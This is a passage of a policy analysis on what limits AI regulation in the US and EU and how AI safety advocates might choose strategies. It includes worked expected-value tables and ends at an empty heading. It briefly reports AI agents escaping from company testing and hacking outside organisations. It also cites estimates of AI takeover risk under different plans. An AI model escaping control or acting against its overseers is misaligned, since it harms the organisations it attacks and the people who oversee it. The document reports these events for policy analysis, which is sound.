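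Since April 2026, the constraint in the White House has remained a lack of political will, reinforced by organised opposition. Technology executives helped to stop the May signing and probably to shorten the access period. But the industry does not have a veto, since the administration blocked Anthropic's models when it wanted to, despite the cost to a large company. Mythos made the president's advisers care about AI risk for a few weeks, but not enough to turn a voluntary programme into a standing rule. The evidence is fairly strong that neither problem recognition nor implementation capacity was the main obstacle. It is less clear how much was due to the president's own views and how much to lobbying, since the executives may have been lobbying people who already agreed with them.

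In Congress, organised opposition is more likely to be the main obstacle, as in the privacy debate since 2022, because a federal law would probably override state laws that many Democrats want to keep. This conclusion is tentative because only about seven months passed between the Mythos announcement and the Associated Press report, and the fastest rule in the four historical cases took four months. A bill backed by the majority leader could still move quickly.

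States have passed AI laws that Congress has not, and their problem is likely to be implementation capacity. New York and Illinois will start enforcing their laws in January 2027, but the federal agency best able to help them evaluate frontier models has no permanent director and no longer publishes its findings.

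## AI in the European Union

The European Union already has a law that binds developers of frontier models, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and finds that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

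Now that the Act is law, it could fail only in rule-writing or enforcement, unless politicians change it. They have done so once already, in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI. This category covers AI for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Actual or current start |
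| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

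### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models pose "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks or loss of control, have extra duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office gained on 2 August 2026:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
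2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer has to give them access, including to source code.
3. It can order the developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to wait for a national regulator, unlike the authorities that had to wait for Ireland's regulator in the large privacy cases.

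National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The July amendment moved some of this work to the AI Office, which now also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms.

The technical detail comes from two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most members of the organisations' joint committee on AI come from industry. Using a standard is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company has complied if it follows an officially recognised one.

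Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The company has to recognise that the product is high-risk, check it against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, and declare that it complies. Usually no outside auditor is involved, but a national authority can inspect the product once it is on sale. This works well only if the standards committee explains how to measure accuracy, the member state names an authority, and the authority employs somebody who can check the company's tests.

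### What was ready by August 2026

The standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues report that they are now due in the last quarter of 2026, after the date when the rules for standalone high-risk systems were originally due to apply. The Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

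Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said that effective enforcement would depend on states naming authorities properly and giving them enough resources. It did not say how many states had done so.

The AI Office has grown, though more slowly than its critics wanted.

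| Date | AI Office staff | Staff working on the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 85 | About 30 |
| Late summer 2025 | About 125 | – |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Around 1 August 2026 | – | 71 in the safety and compliance units |
| Planned for 2027 | – | About 40 more posts in those two units |

The first row comes from Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200 people working on the rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* is the source for 2025, and Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* is the source for spring 2026. The last two rows come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36 people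 in late July, slightly below the earlier official figure.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people in 2027, although they also do other work. That is well short of Voss's 200 but close to the pace needed to reach 160 by 2030.

The new posts may add less capacity than they seem to. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office would get 38 more people to monitor AI companies. In November 2025 the Commission had estimated that the duties it wanted to move to the Office, together with a new testing scheme, would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of them from elsewhere in the Commission, which leaves the same number, 38. The extra people may therefore be needed mainly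 for the Office's extra duties, and they probably overlap with the posts planned for 2027.

The Office has also had difficulty hiring. At least two of its staff moved to its British counterpart in 2025. Under the amendment, the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the amendment includes no funding, and the posts the Commission has advertised are for contract staff.

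### The first requests to AI companies

EU legislators chose to leave a year between the start of developers' duties and the start of enforcement, so until August 2026 the AI Office, like CAISI, could only ask for access to a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic later offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

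The Office used its new powers quickly. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that on 31 July the Commission was already talking to both companies about the agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

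In September, a Commission spokesman said AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

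As of early December, there is no public record of a fine or an order to restrict a model. Four months is a short time, so this is weak evidence of how willing the Office is to act. In its first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened several cases and issued no fines.

A more serious problem is that the AI Act may not cover these incidents at all, because the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research applies to testing. But the exemption can't apply to everything that happens before release, because a developer has to notify the AI Office when it expects a model still in training to reach the threshold for systemic risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that 24 developers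 have signed, also requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to amend the law to cover such incidents.

The Act also gives developers extra time, generally until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Which experts are missing

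A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one for AI by 2 August 2026. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists 19 of the 27 member states as having sandboxes for financial technology in 2024. Many governments therefore know how to run one.

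An AI sandbox needs a wider range of experts because its staff have to judge products against rules on health, safety and fundamental rights, in fields as different as hiring and medicine. For the applicant-ranking software, the authority needs people who can test a model statistically and people who know when a difference between groups amounts to illegal discrimination. The same officials may have to help a company in the sandbox and later enforce the law against it.

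Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which would let companies choose the most lenient one. Other companies may stay away, because a sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules or give a company the legal presumption that it complies. Sandboxes are therefore a weak substitute for finished standards.

AI agents make the shortage of technical experts worse. An agent can take many steps without a person approving each one, and it may behave differently in every new setting. An official who tests it once before release may learn little about what it will do later. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" safeguards and largely leaves developers to decide what is appropriate. An official who disagrees with a developer's decision has to know enough about current safety methods to say what the developer should have done.

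Some of the difficulties that Gardhouse and colleagues describe come from the law itself. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can supervise them, but the Act does not clearly oblige the businesses using those systems to apply the measures the maker recommends. Only legislators can add that duty. It can also be hard to tell which systems are high-risk. An agent that reviews leases, for example, might become high-risk if somebody uses it in a court case. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. Better-trained officials could settle some of these doubts.

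### The case for the delay and the objections

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would make the rules much more expensive to follow and could slow innovation. It estimated that the amendments together could save €297 million to €433 million, and said they would not reduce protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

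The argument about cost is reasonable. A company that designed its own compliance tests in 2026 might have had to repeat the work when the standards appeared, and in some countries it might not have known which authority to ask for advice. Small companies would have found these problems hardest to handle.

The claim that protection would not suffer is much weaker, because someone rejected by faulty hiring software in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider digital package, calling it a rollback of rights.

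The Commission also had alternatives. The Act lets it write temporary "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, though it would have needed experts and time. It could also have proposed a shorter delay. Yet it did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no meaningful options to compare.

The amendment delayed the rules, but it also banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. The guide also says that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is nearly right, but the amendment weakened one existing duty. Since February 2025 companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this.

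### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation for the postponement is that the EU was not ready. What was missing is documented, and the standards would have been late even without lobbying for a delay.

Industry and some governments also wanted lighter rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled one out within days, then in November proposed a delay. The standards were already late in July, so their lateness alone does not explain the change of position. But the change was smaller than it looks, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said in June that late standards might justify postponing parts of the Act.

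The choice of dates gives some further support to this explanation. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules for standalone systems would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Confirmation in January 2027, for example, would have started the rules that July. The final law fixed the start at December 2027, five months later than in that example. But a fixed date helps companies plan, so legislators may have had a good reason to prefer it.

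The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also made changes unrelated to late standards. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as high-risk. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it also moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into a separate law because the two sets of rules might overlap. Companies had asked for simpler rules, but overlapping laws are also a sign of poor design.

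The original timetable is evidence of poor design. Legislators set fixed dates for rules that depended on standards nobody had written and on authorities that 27 governments still had to name. When the standards and authorities were late, the EU had to choose between starting the rules without them and passing another law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over regulated products delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in April 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have started.

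The rules for general-purpose models, which apply to some of the world's richest companies, became enforceable on schedule despite US threats of tariffs over European technology rules. This counts against the idea that industry simply got its way.

Further evidence could separate the explanations better.

| Evidence | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Committee minutes show that work on the standards stopped for lack of experts | The EU was not ready |
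| The minutes show that companies deliberately slowed the work | Organised opposition caused some of the unreadiness |
| Commission papers from July to November 2025 discuss company or government demands more than missing standards | Pressure for lighter rules decided the matter |
| Companies or governments ask for another delay after the standards and authorities are ready | They want lighter rules |
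| Standards and authorities are ready, but companies still can't tell which rules apply to them | The law was badly designed |

### The constraint in Europe

A lack of implementation capacity was most likely the main limit on regulating high-risk systems up to August 2026. If companies had stopped lobbying, the rules would have started on time, but without standards and, in some countries, without a working authority. The Commission would have lost its main argument for a delay if the standards and authorities had been ready. The evidence that capacity was missing is strong, but the conclusion that it mattered more than opposition is tentative. Missing capacity and opposition also reinforced each other, because companies that wanted lighter rules could cite the late standards as a respectable reason to ask for more time.

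The limiting factor may be different by late 2027. If the standards arrive on time and governments fund their authorities, a second postponement would point to opposition or weak political will. The critic Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, already considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

Until August 2026, the main constraint on regulating frontier models was the AI Office's lack of legal power. The Office now has that power and has used it, so the next limit is likely to be either its small technical staff or the Act's exemption for research. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic should help show which. If the Office gets the documents it needs but cannot judge whether the companies' safeguards were adequate, it has too few experts. If it finds the safeguards inadequate and a court rules that the Act does not cover testing, the EU will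 need to change the law.

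## How to choose an advocacy strategy for AI safety

The best first priority for an advocacy group with a limited budget differs between Washington, the American states and Brussels, because different things limit regulation in each.

| If this binds | Work that helps | Where it seems to matter most in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem recognition | Briefings, public campaigns, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI models | International bodies, and officials who worry about cyberattacks but not loss of control |
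| Organised opposition | Coalitions, elections, bargaining over the terms of a bill | The US Congress |
| Implementation capacity | Agency budgets, technical hiring, standards, audits, draft rules kept ready for a crisis | State regulators, the EU's AI Office and the European standards bodies |

When opponents are blocking a law, advocates need votes more than evidence. They can form alliances, help sympathetic candidates win, or offer a trade, such as accepting a federal law that overrides state laws in return for compulsory testing of frontier models.

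Work on implementation capacity attracts less attention. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to bring technical experts into government, because states are taking on AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies and large employers usually have. Advocates can help states bring in these experts, join standards committees, or lobby for an agency's budget.

Weak political will is probably the main obstacle in the White House, and it calls for a mix of two approaches. One is electoral pressure, since voters can punish politicians for inaction. The other is to take officials' interest in AI safety as fixed and look for policies that serve goals they already have, as Whittlestone suggests in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines and preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. She insists that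 such policies must really serve both aims, because officials will stop trusting advocates who disguise one aim as another.

### Segerie's case for persuasion first

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argued in a 2026 essay that a lack of political will now limits AI safety more than a lack of research does. He thinks companies and governments are ignoring cheap measures they already know about. When the group SaferAI rated companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59%.

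Segerie describes a pipeline of levels that each policymaker has to move through. Level 0 roughly means having had a serious conversation about the risk, and by Level 3 a politician is trying to do something about it. He counts about three members of Congress at Level 3, citing Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to make companies test their models for loss of control, and Bernie Sanders. A country's political will comes from moving the 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce or explain its policies through these levels. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0.

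He blames this partly on how advocates spend their time. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, by one estimate, and he would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. He also points out that of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Some of these figures are weak. The ratio of researchers to advocates comes from the head of another advocacy group. Segerie says the number of members of Congress who discuss artificial general intelligence or loss of control doubles about every 5.5 months. But it grew from a handful in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026, which is about three doublings in three and a half years, or one every 14 months. The faster rate may apply only to recent growth. Segerie also tells readers to discount his argument because his think tank does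 the kind of work he wants more of.

He uses "political will" to mean accepting that a problem exists and being ready to act on it, but most of his essay is about acceptance. The essay is most convincing about the international bodies he knows well. He also knows the EU well, but it already has a binding law, so briefings there are mainly useful for protecting that law from further amendments. He admits he knows less about the United States, where the Mythos episode raised officials' concern about cyberattacks without producing a binding rule.

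### Greenblatt's reply

Segerie's case rests partly on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ in how hard the world tries to stop AI systems from taking control. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which governments make a strong international agreement and slow AI development. His estimate rises to about 45% under Plan D, in which a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to prevent a takeover.

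Segerie first presented the fall in risk from 45% to 7% as what political will could achieve. Greenblatt replied that he now expects a much smaller reduction, and that it depends a lot on how well people implement the plan and on how robust and focused the political will is. He now estimates the risk under Plan A at about 19%, and roughly half that under a nearly ideal version. On these numbers, moving from Plan D to an ordinary Plan A lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, and moving to the nearly ideal version lowers it by another 9 or 10. Roughly a quarter of the possible reduction therefore depends on implementation.

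Segerie answered that good implementation comes largely from deep political will. He is partly right, since a government that cares about an agreement will pay for inspectors. But governments often pass laws and then fail to fund them, so a government that is willing to sign an agreement may not be willing to carry it out.

Plan A, the subject of the AI 2040 scenario that Greenblatt helped write, is also unlikely. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's writers individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point and lowered the chance of Plan D by the same amount, the risk of takeover would fall by about 0.26 points. That would be a large benefit if the estimates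 are anywhere near right, but they are personal judgements, and nobody knows how much campaigning it takes to gain that one point.

In 2025, Greenblatt advised concentrating on Plans C and D, in which safety depends largely on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He saw raising political will as the main task only under Plan E.

### Have AI safety campaigns worked?

AI safety advocates' clearest successes came from private meetings in 2023. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* traces the UK's testing institute and the first international AI safety summit to their repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's AI order and the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act as further successes. Several of these gains proved fragile. President Trump cancelled the order, and the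 EU has delayed other parts of the Act.

Leicht argues that expert briefings for politicians no longer work as well as they did in 2023. Back then, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Now they think they understand it, and their aides can quickly find out which side an expert took in the fight over California's SB 1047. Briefings have become ordinary lobbying, in which votes and allies matter more than expertise.

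Direct persuasion can still achieve something. A single employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of Parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement on superintelligence, and a series of parliamentary hearings followed. That is a lot for one person, but so far the results are limited to agenda-setting. Research also suggests that persuasion has modest effects. In one study cited by Segerie, ten minutes of doorstep conversation moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates need to return several times, and that officials should hear the same message from independent people.

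Public protest has even less of a record on AI, so its supporters rely on evidence from other causes. Social Change Lab, a research group, studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. This may not carry over to AI, because home insulation is familiar and popular, while stopping the development of superintelligence would threaten some of the world's richest companies.

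It is also hard to separate the effect of campaigns from the effect of improvements in AI. Politicians became more interested as models improved, and might have done so without any advocacy. Segerie concedes that Mythos may have done more to make officials aware of cyberattacks than all civil society groups combined.

### What the midterm elections changed

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that political funds backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the November 2026 elections. The candidates they backed in safe races won, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Before these results, the technology industry's political spending had looked like a strong reason for politicians to avoid AI regulation.

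Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI funds lost. Democrats won control of Congress that day, and many of these Republicans would have lost anyway. Public First, a group that favours AI safeguards, therefore overstated the result when it called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Still, a politician who wants to regulate AI now has less reason to fear the industry's money.

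Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that anger about data centres helped Democrats win. This is weaker evidence of support for AI safety, because someone who objects to a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about frontier models. A coalition with such voters could help pass a law, but advocates would have to bargain over its contents.

### Counting on a wake-up call

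Some advocates expect an AI disaster or near-disaster to do their work for them. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Near-misses rarely make headlines. If safeguards stop most small harms, the first harm that gets through may be the work of a determined group and may be very large.
- People may not notice in time that AI was involved. After a cyberattack, the power failures come first, and investigators may need months to establish that the attackers used AI. By then Congress may have passed a law about firewalls.
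- The public may wake up to something else. A deepfake that causes a stock market panic would lead to rules on deepfakes, and a wave of job losses would bring in unions and employers, who have little reason to consult today's AI safety experts.
- The first shock probably has the largest effect, because politicians take sides after it and are harder to move next time.

Events in 2026 support about half of this. Near-misses can evidently get politicians' attention. Mythos alarmed the Treasury secretary without causing a disaster, and members of both parties reacted when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July. But the government's response to Mythos dealt only with cyberattacks, and companies may ignore it, which is close to what Leicht predicted.

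Even campaigners for much stricter rules are unwilling to wait. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

A shock is more useful to people who have already written the law they want. The blogger gabsherm gives three American examples in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days and grew largely out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations a federal commission had published nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. The surveillance powers in the 2001 PATRIOT Act came from earlier proposals that had lacked enough political support.

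All three examples are successes, so they don't show how many prepared drafts were never used. In each case, the draft also came from people inside government or with close ties to it. An outside group therefore needs both a good draft and congressional staff who have read it before a crisis and will take the group's calls during one. The PATRIOT Act is also a warning that legislators in a hurry may pass whatever draft is ready without examining it closely.

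This kind of preparation costs little. Funding investigators who can quickly establish whether AI contributed to an attack or an outbreak would also help, as Leicht recommends, because the opportunity for policy change may pass before anyone knows the cause.

### Ball's worry about premature rules

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes the risks seriously but fears that early rules will lock in the wrong approach. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he used the example of AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers might give a model a very long working memory, and regulators could then treat it much like today's models. Or the model might constantly rewrite its own internal settings, so that what a regulator tested in January would be a different system by March. Ball thinks it would be a mistake to choose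 rules before knowing which method developers will use.

He does not want to wait indefinitely. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released a model that reasoned through problems step by step, and he changed his view of the urgency. A year later he supported the less demanding SB 53. He also accepts early action against well-defined threats, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption.

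The history of genetically modified crops supports his concern. The US Agriculture Department began trying to replace its 1987 rules in 2008 and succeeded only in 2020, and a court brought the old rules back in 2024. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the counterargument that a government that waits for certainty may miss its chance, while one that starts early can learn from its mistakes. Starting early works only if somebody can change the rules easily, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can. An AI law could, for example, let the regulator update its technical thresholds every year and make parts of the law expire unless legislators renew them.

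Waiting also has drawbacks. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that the June executive order had in practice created a licensing system for frontier models, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that, by its own terms, the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Both can be accurate, because officials blocked Anthropic's models through export controls, not through the order. With no agreed standards ready, they improvised, so Ball's complaint also supports writing the criteria in advance.

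In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His new employer has an interest in light regulation, but he made his main argument before he took the job. In the same interview he praised the state transparency laws and the growth of independent organisations that check companies' safety claims. He also criticised the classified testing run by the intelligence agencies, because it lets a few officials who know little about frontier AI make the decisions.

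### Pahlka's case for capacity before mandates

Jennifer Pahlka, who has spent years trying to improve government technology, thinks legislators rely too much on rules and too little on the people who carry them out. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes how a sensible law can go wrong:

1. Legislators write a flexible rule. A federal law on computer security, for example, offers about 300 protective measures from which a team can choose.
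2. Each office below them issues its own guidance, which is a little more specific and a little stricter.
3. Managers who lack technical knowledge have to approve the result. They can't judge which measures matter, but they know they will get the blame if something goes wrong.
4. The team therefore has to implement all 300 measures. This can add months or years, and it leaves less time for the testing that would make the system secure.

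Hiring has a similar problem. In 2017 a young programmer, Jack Cable, beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in the Pentagon's software. When he applied for a job there, a personnel officer who did not understand his CV rejected him and advised him to sell computers at a shop for a few years. He got the job only after senior officials stepped in.

Pahlka would ask an agency what stops it from doing its work and remove the obstacle. When congressional staff asked her how to force one agency to perform better, she found that the agency could hardly move money between projects, and she suggested a more flexible fund. AI regulators might need the freedom to let engineers choose whom to hire for engineering jobs, or to buy computing power quickly.

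Pahlka's essay covers only the government's own use of AI, and it relies on examples instead of systematic evidence. Its argument needs care when applied to the regulation of companies, because an official who approves a government website has strong reasons to be cautious, while one who supervises a rich company may face pressure to be lenient. The supervisor that missed AIG's swaps, for example, was not too rigid. Pahlka's point about judgement applies better to companies, since an inspector who can't tell which safeguards matter will either demand all of them or accept whatever the company offers.

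In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that the early push for binding rules had lost AI safety advocates goodwill by imposing immediate burdens for benefits that nobody could yet see, and had united opponents who would organise faster next time. Testing institutes had built up expertise and met little resistance, so he thought advocates should have put more of their early effort into them.

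The British institute's record supports his view, but the White House told the American institute to stop publishing. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers because legislators passed a binding law early. Capacity without a legal mandate is easier to obtain but also easier to ignore. Where a law already exists, as in the EU and three American states, Pahlka's order of priorities makes sense. Where none exists, advocates probably need to work on both capacity and a mandate.

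### A worked decision

Suppose a group can spend its money on campaigning or on building capacity, but isn't sure whether regulation is limited by a lack of recognition or a lack of capacity. These invented figures show how much good each option would do.

| Strategy | If recognition binds | If capacity binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigning | 10 | 2 |
| Building capacity | 1 | 8 |

Let *p* be the chance that recognition is the constraint. The expected value of campaigning is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. The expected value of building capacity is *p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 7*p*. Campaigning is therefore better when *p* is above 0.4. If *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, the group can campaign even though recognition is probably not the constraint, because campaigning does slightly more good than building capacity when each is the right choice (10 against 8) and when each is the wrong one (2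 against 1).

At a probability of 0.4, either strategy has an expected value of 5.2. If the group could find out for certain which constraint binds, it would always choose the right strategy, and its expected value would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. A better diagnosis is therefore worth up to 3.6, more than half of what the group could expect without it. It is worth much less to a group that is already fairly sure which constraint binds.

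Opposition is a third possibility, and building a coalition is a third strategy. Suppose the chances are 20% for recognition, 50% for opposition and 30% for capacity.

| Strategy | If recognition binds | If opposition binds | If capacity binds | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigning | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Building a coalition | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Building capacity | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3.1 |

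The coalition is the best strategy. A group that had never considered opposition would have compared only the 20% and the 30%, correctly calculated a *p* of 0.4, and concluded that campaigning and capacity were equally good, overlooking the coalition.

Lead times can also change which strategy is best. Suppose a campaign takes one year to produce results, a coalition takes two and building agency capacity takes three, and that results lose 20% of their value for each year of delay because AI keeps advancing. The expected values fall to 3.3 for the campaign, 3.5 for the coalition and 1.6 for agency capacity. If results lose 30% a year, the values are 2.9, 2.7 and 1.1. The campaign overtakes the coalition when the loss reaches about 25% a year. People who expect very powerful AI soon should therefore favour faster strategies than people who expect it later, even if they agree about everything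 else.

But a long lead time can also be a reason to start early. If a law will pass in two years and the agency needs three to get ready, the law will go unenforced for one year if the agency starts today, and for three if it waits until the law passes. Pahlka cites a government estimate that a federal rule takes four years on average, far longer than Bednar's figure of ten months, which leaves out the drafting stage.

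Diminishing returns are a reason to split a budget across strategies. Suppose the expected values in the second table are the benefit of the first $1 million spent on each strategy, and each further million in the same strategy is worth half as much as the one before. Ignoring delays, a funder who spends $4 million on the coalition gets 5.5 + 2.75 + 1.375 + 0.6875, or about 10.3. Spending $2 million on the coalition and $1 million on each of the other two strategies gives 15.45, about 50% more.

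Returns depend on what everyone has spent, so a group should check what others are funding across the field before choosing a strategy. If other funders have already put $1 million into the coalition, the next million is worth 2.75 there and 4.1 in campaigning. Whittlestone likewise wants advocates to raise interest, work within existing interest and prepare for a surge at the same time, but doubts that any single organisation can do all three.

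Small budgets may be an exception. If Segerie is right that one meeting with a minister achieves almost nothing but several achieve something, the returns to campaigning rise before they fall. A group that can hold only five meetings should hold them with one or two ministers, and a small funder may do better to fund one strategy adequately than to split its money among three.

### When to change course

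A group should update its probabilities when new evidence arrives, and sometimes change its strategy too. In the first version of the example, a group that starts with even odds between recognition and capacity would choose campaigning, which is worth 6, over building capacity, which is worth 4.5. Suppose officials then see striking new evidence of a danger but still write no rule, because no agency could enforce one. If that is three times as likely when capacity binds as when recognition does, the chance that recognition binds falls to 25%. Campaigning is then worth 4 and building capacity 6.25, so the group should switch to building capacity.

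| What happens | What it suggests | What to do more of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials repeat the case for action in public but schedule nothing | They recognise the problem, and something else is stopping them | Elections, coalitions and bargaining |
| A bill's main opponents accept its terms, and it still stalls | Political will is weak | Linking the bill to goals its sponsors already have |
| A law is about to take effect, and the agency's posts are still empty | Capacity is short | Budgets, hiring and standards |
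| An agency finds a serious fault, and the developer may ignore it | The agency lacks legal power | Lobbying the legislature for that power |
| An accident puts AI at the top of the news | A policy window has opened | Promoting a draft law that is ready |
| Better evidence shows that a risk is small | Officials may be overestimating the danger | Relaxing the rule |

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will be a useful test of what has blocked federal AI legislation. Many of them had objected to federal AI bills that would override state laws, and they will be able to write one that doesn't. If no committee takes up such a bill, weak political will was a bigger obstacle than it seemed, and Democrats' opposition mattered less. If a bill passes and the president vetoes it, advocates will need either the president's agreement or two-thirds of both chambers, which means many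 Republican votes.

### How each strategy can fail

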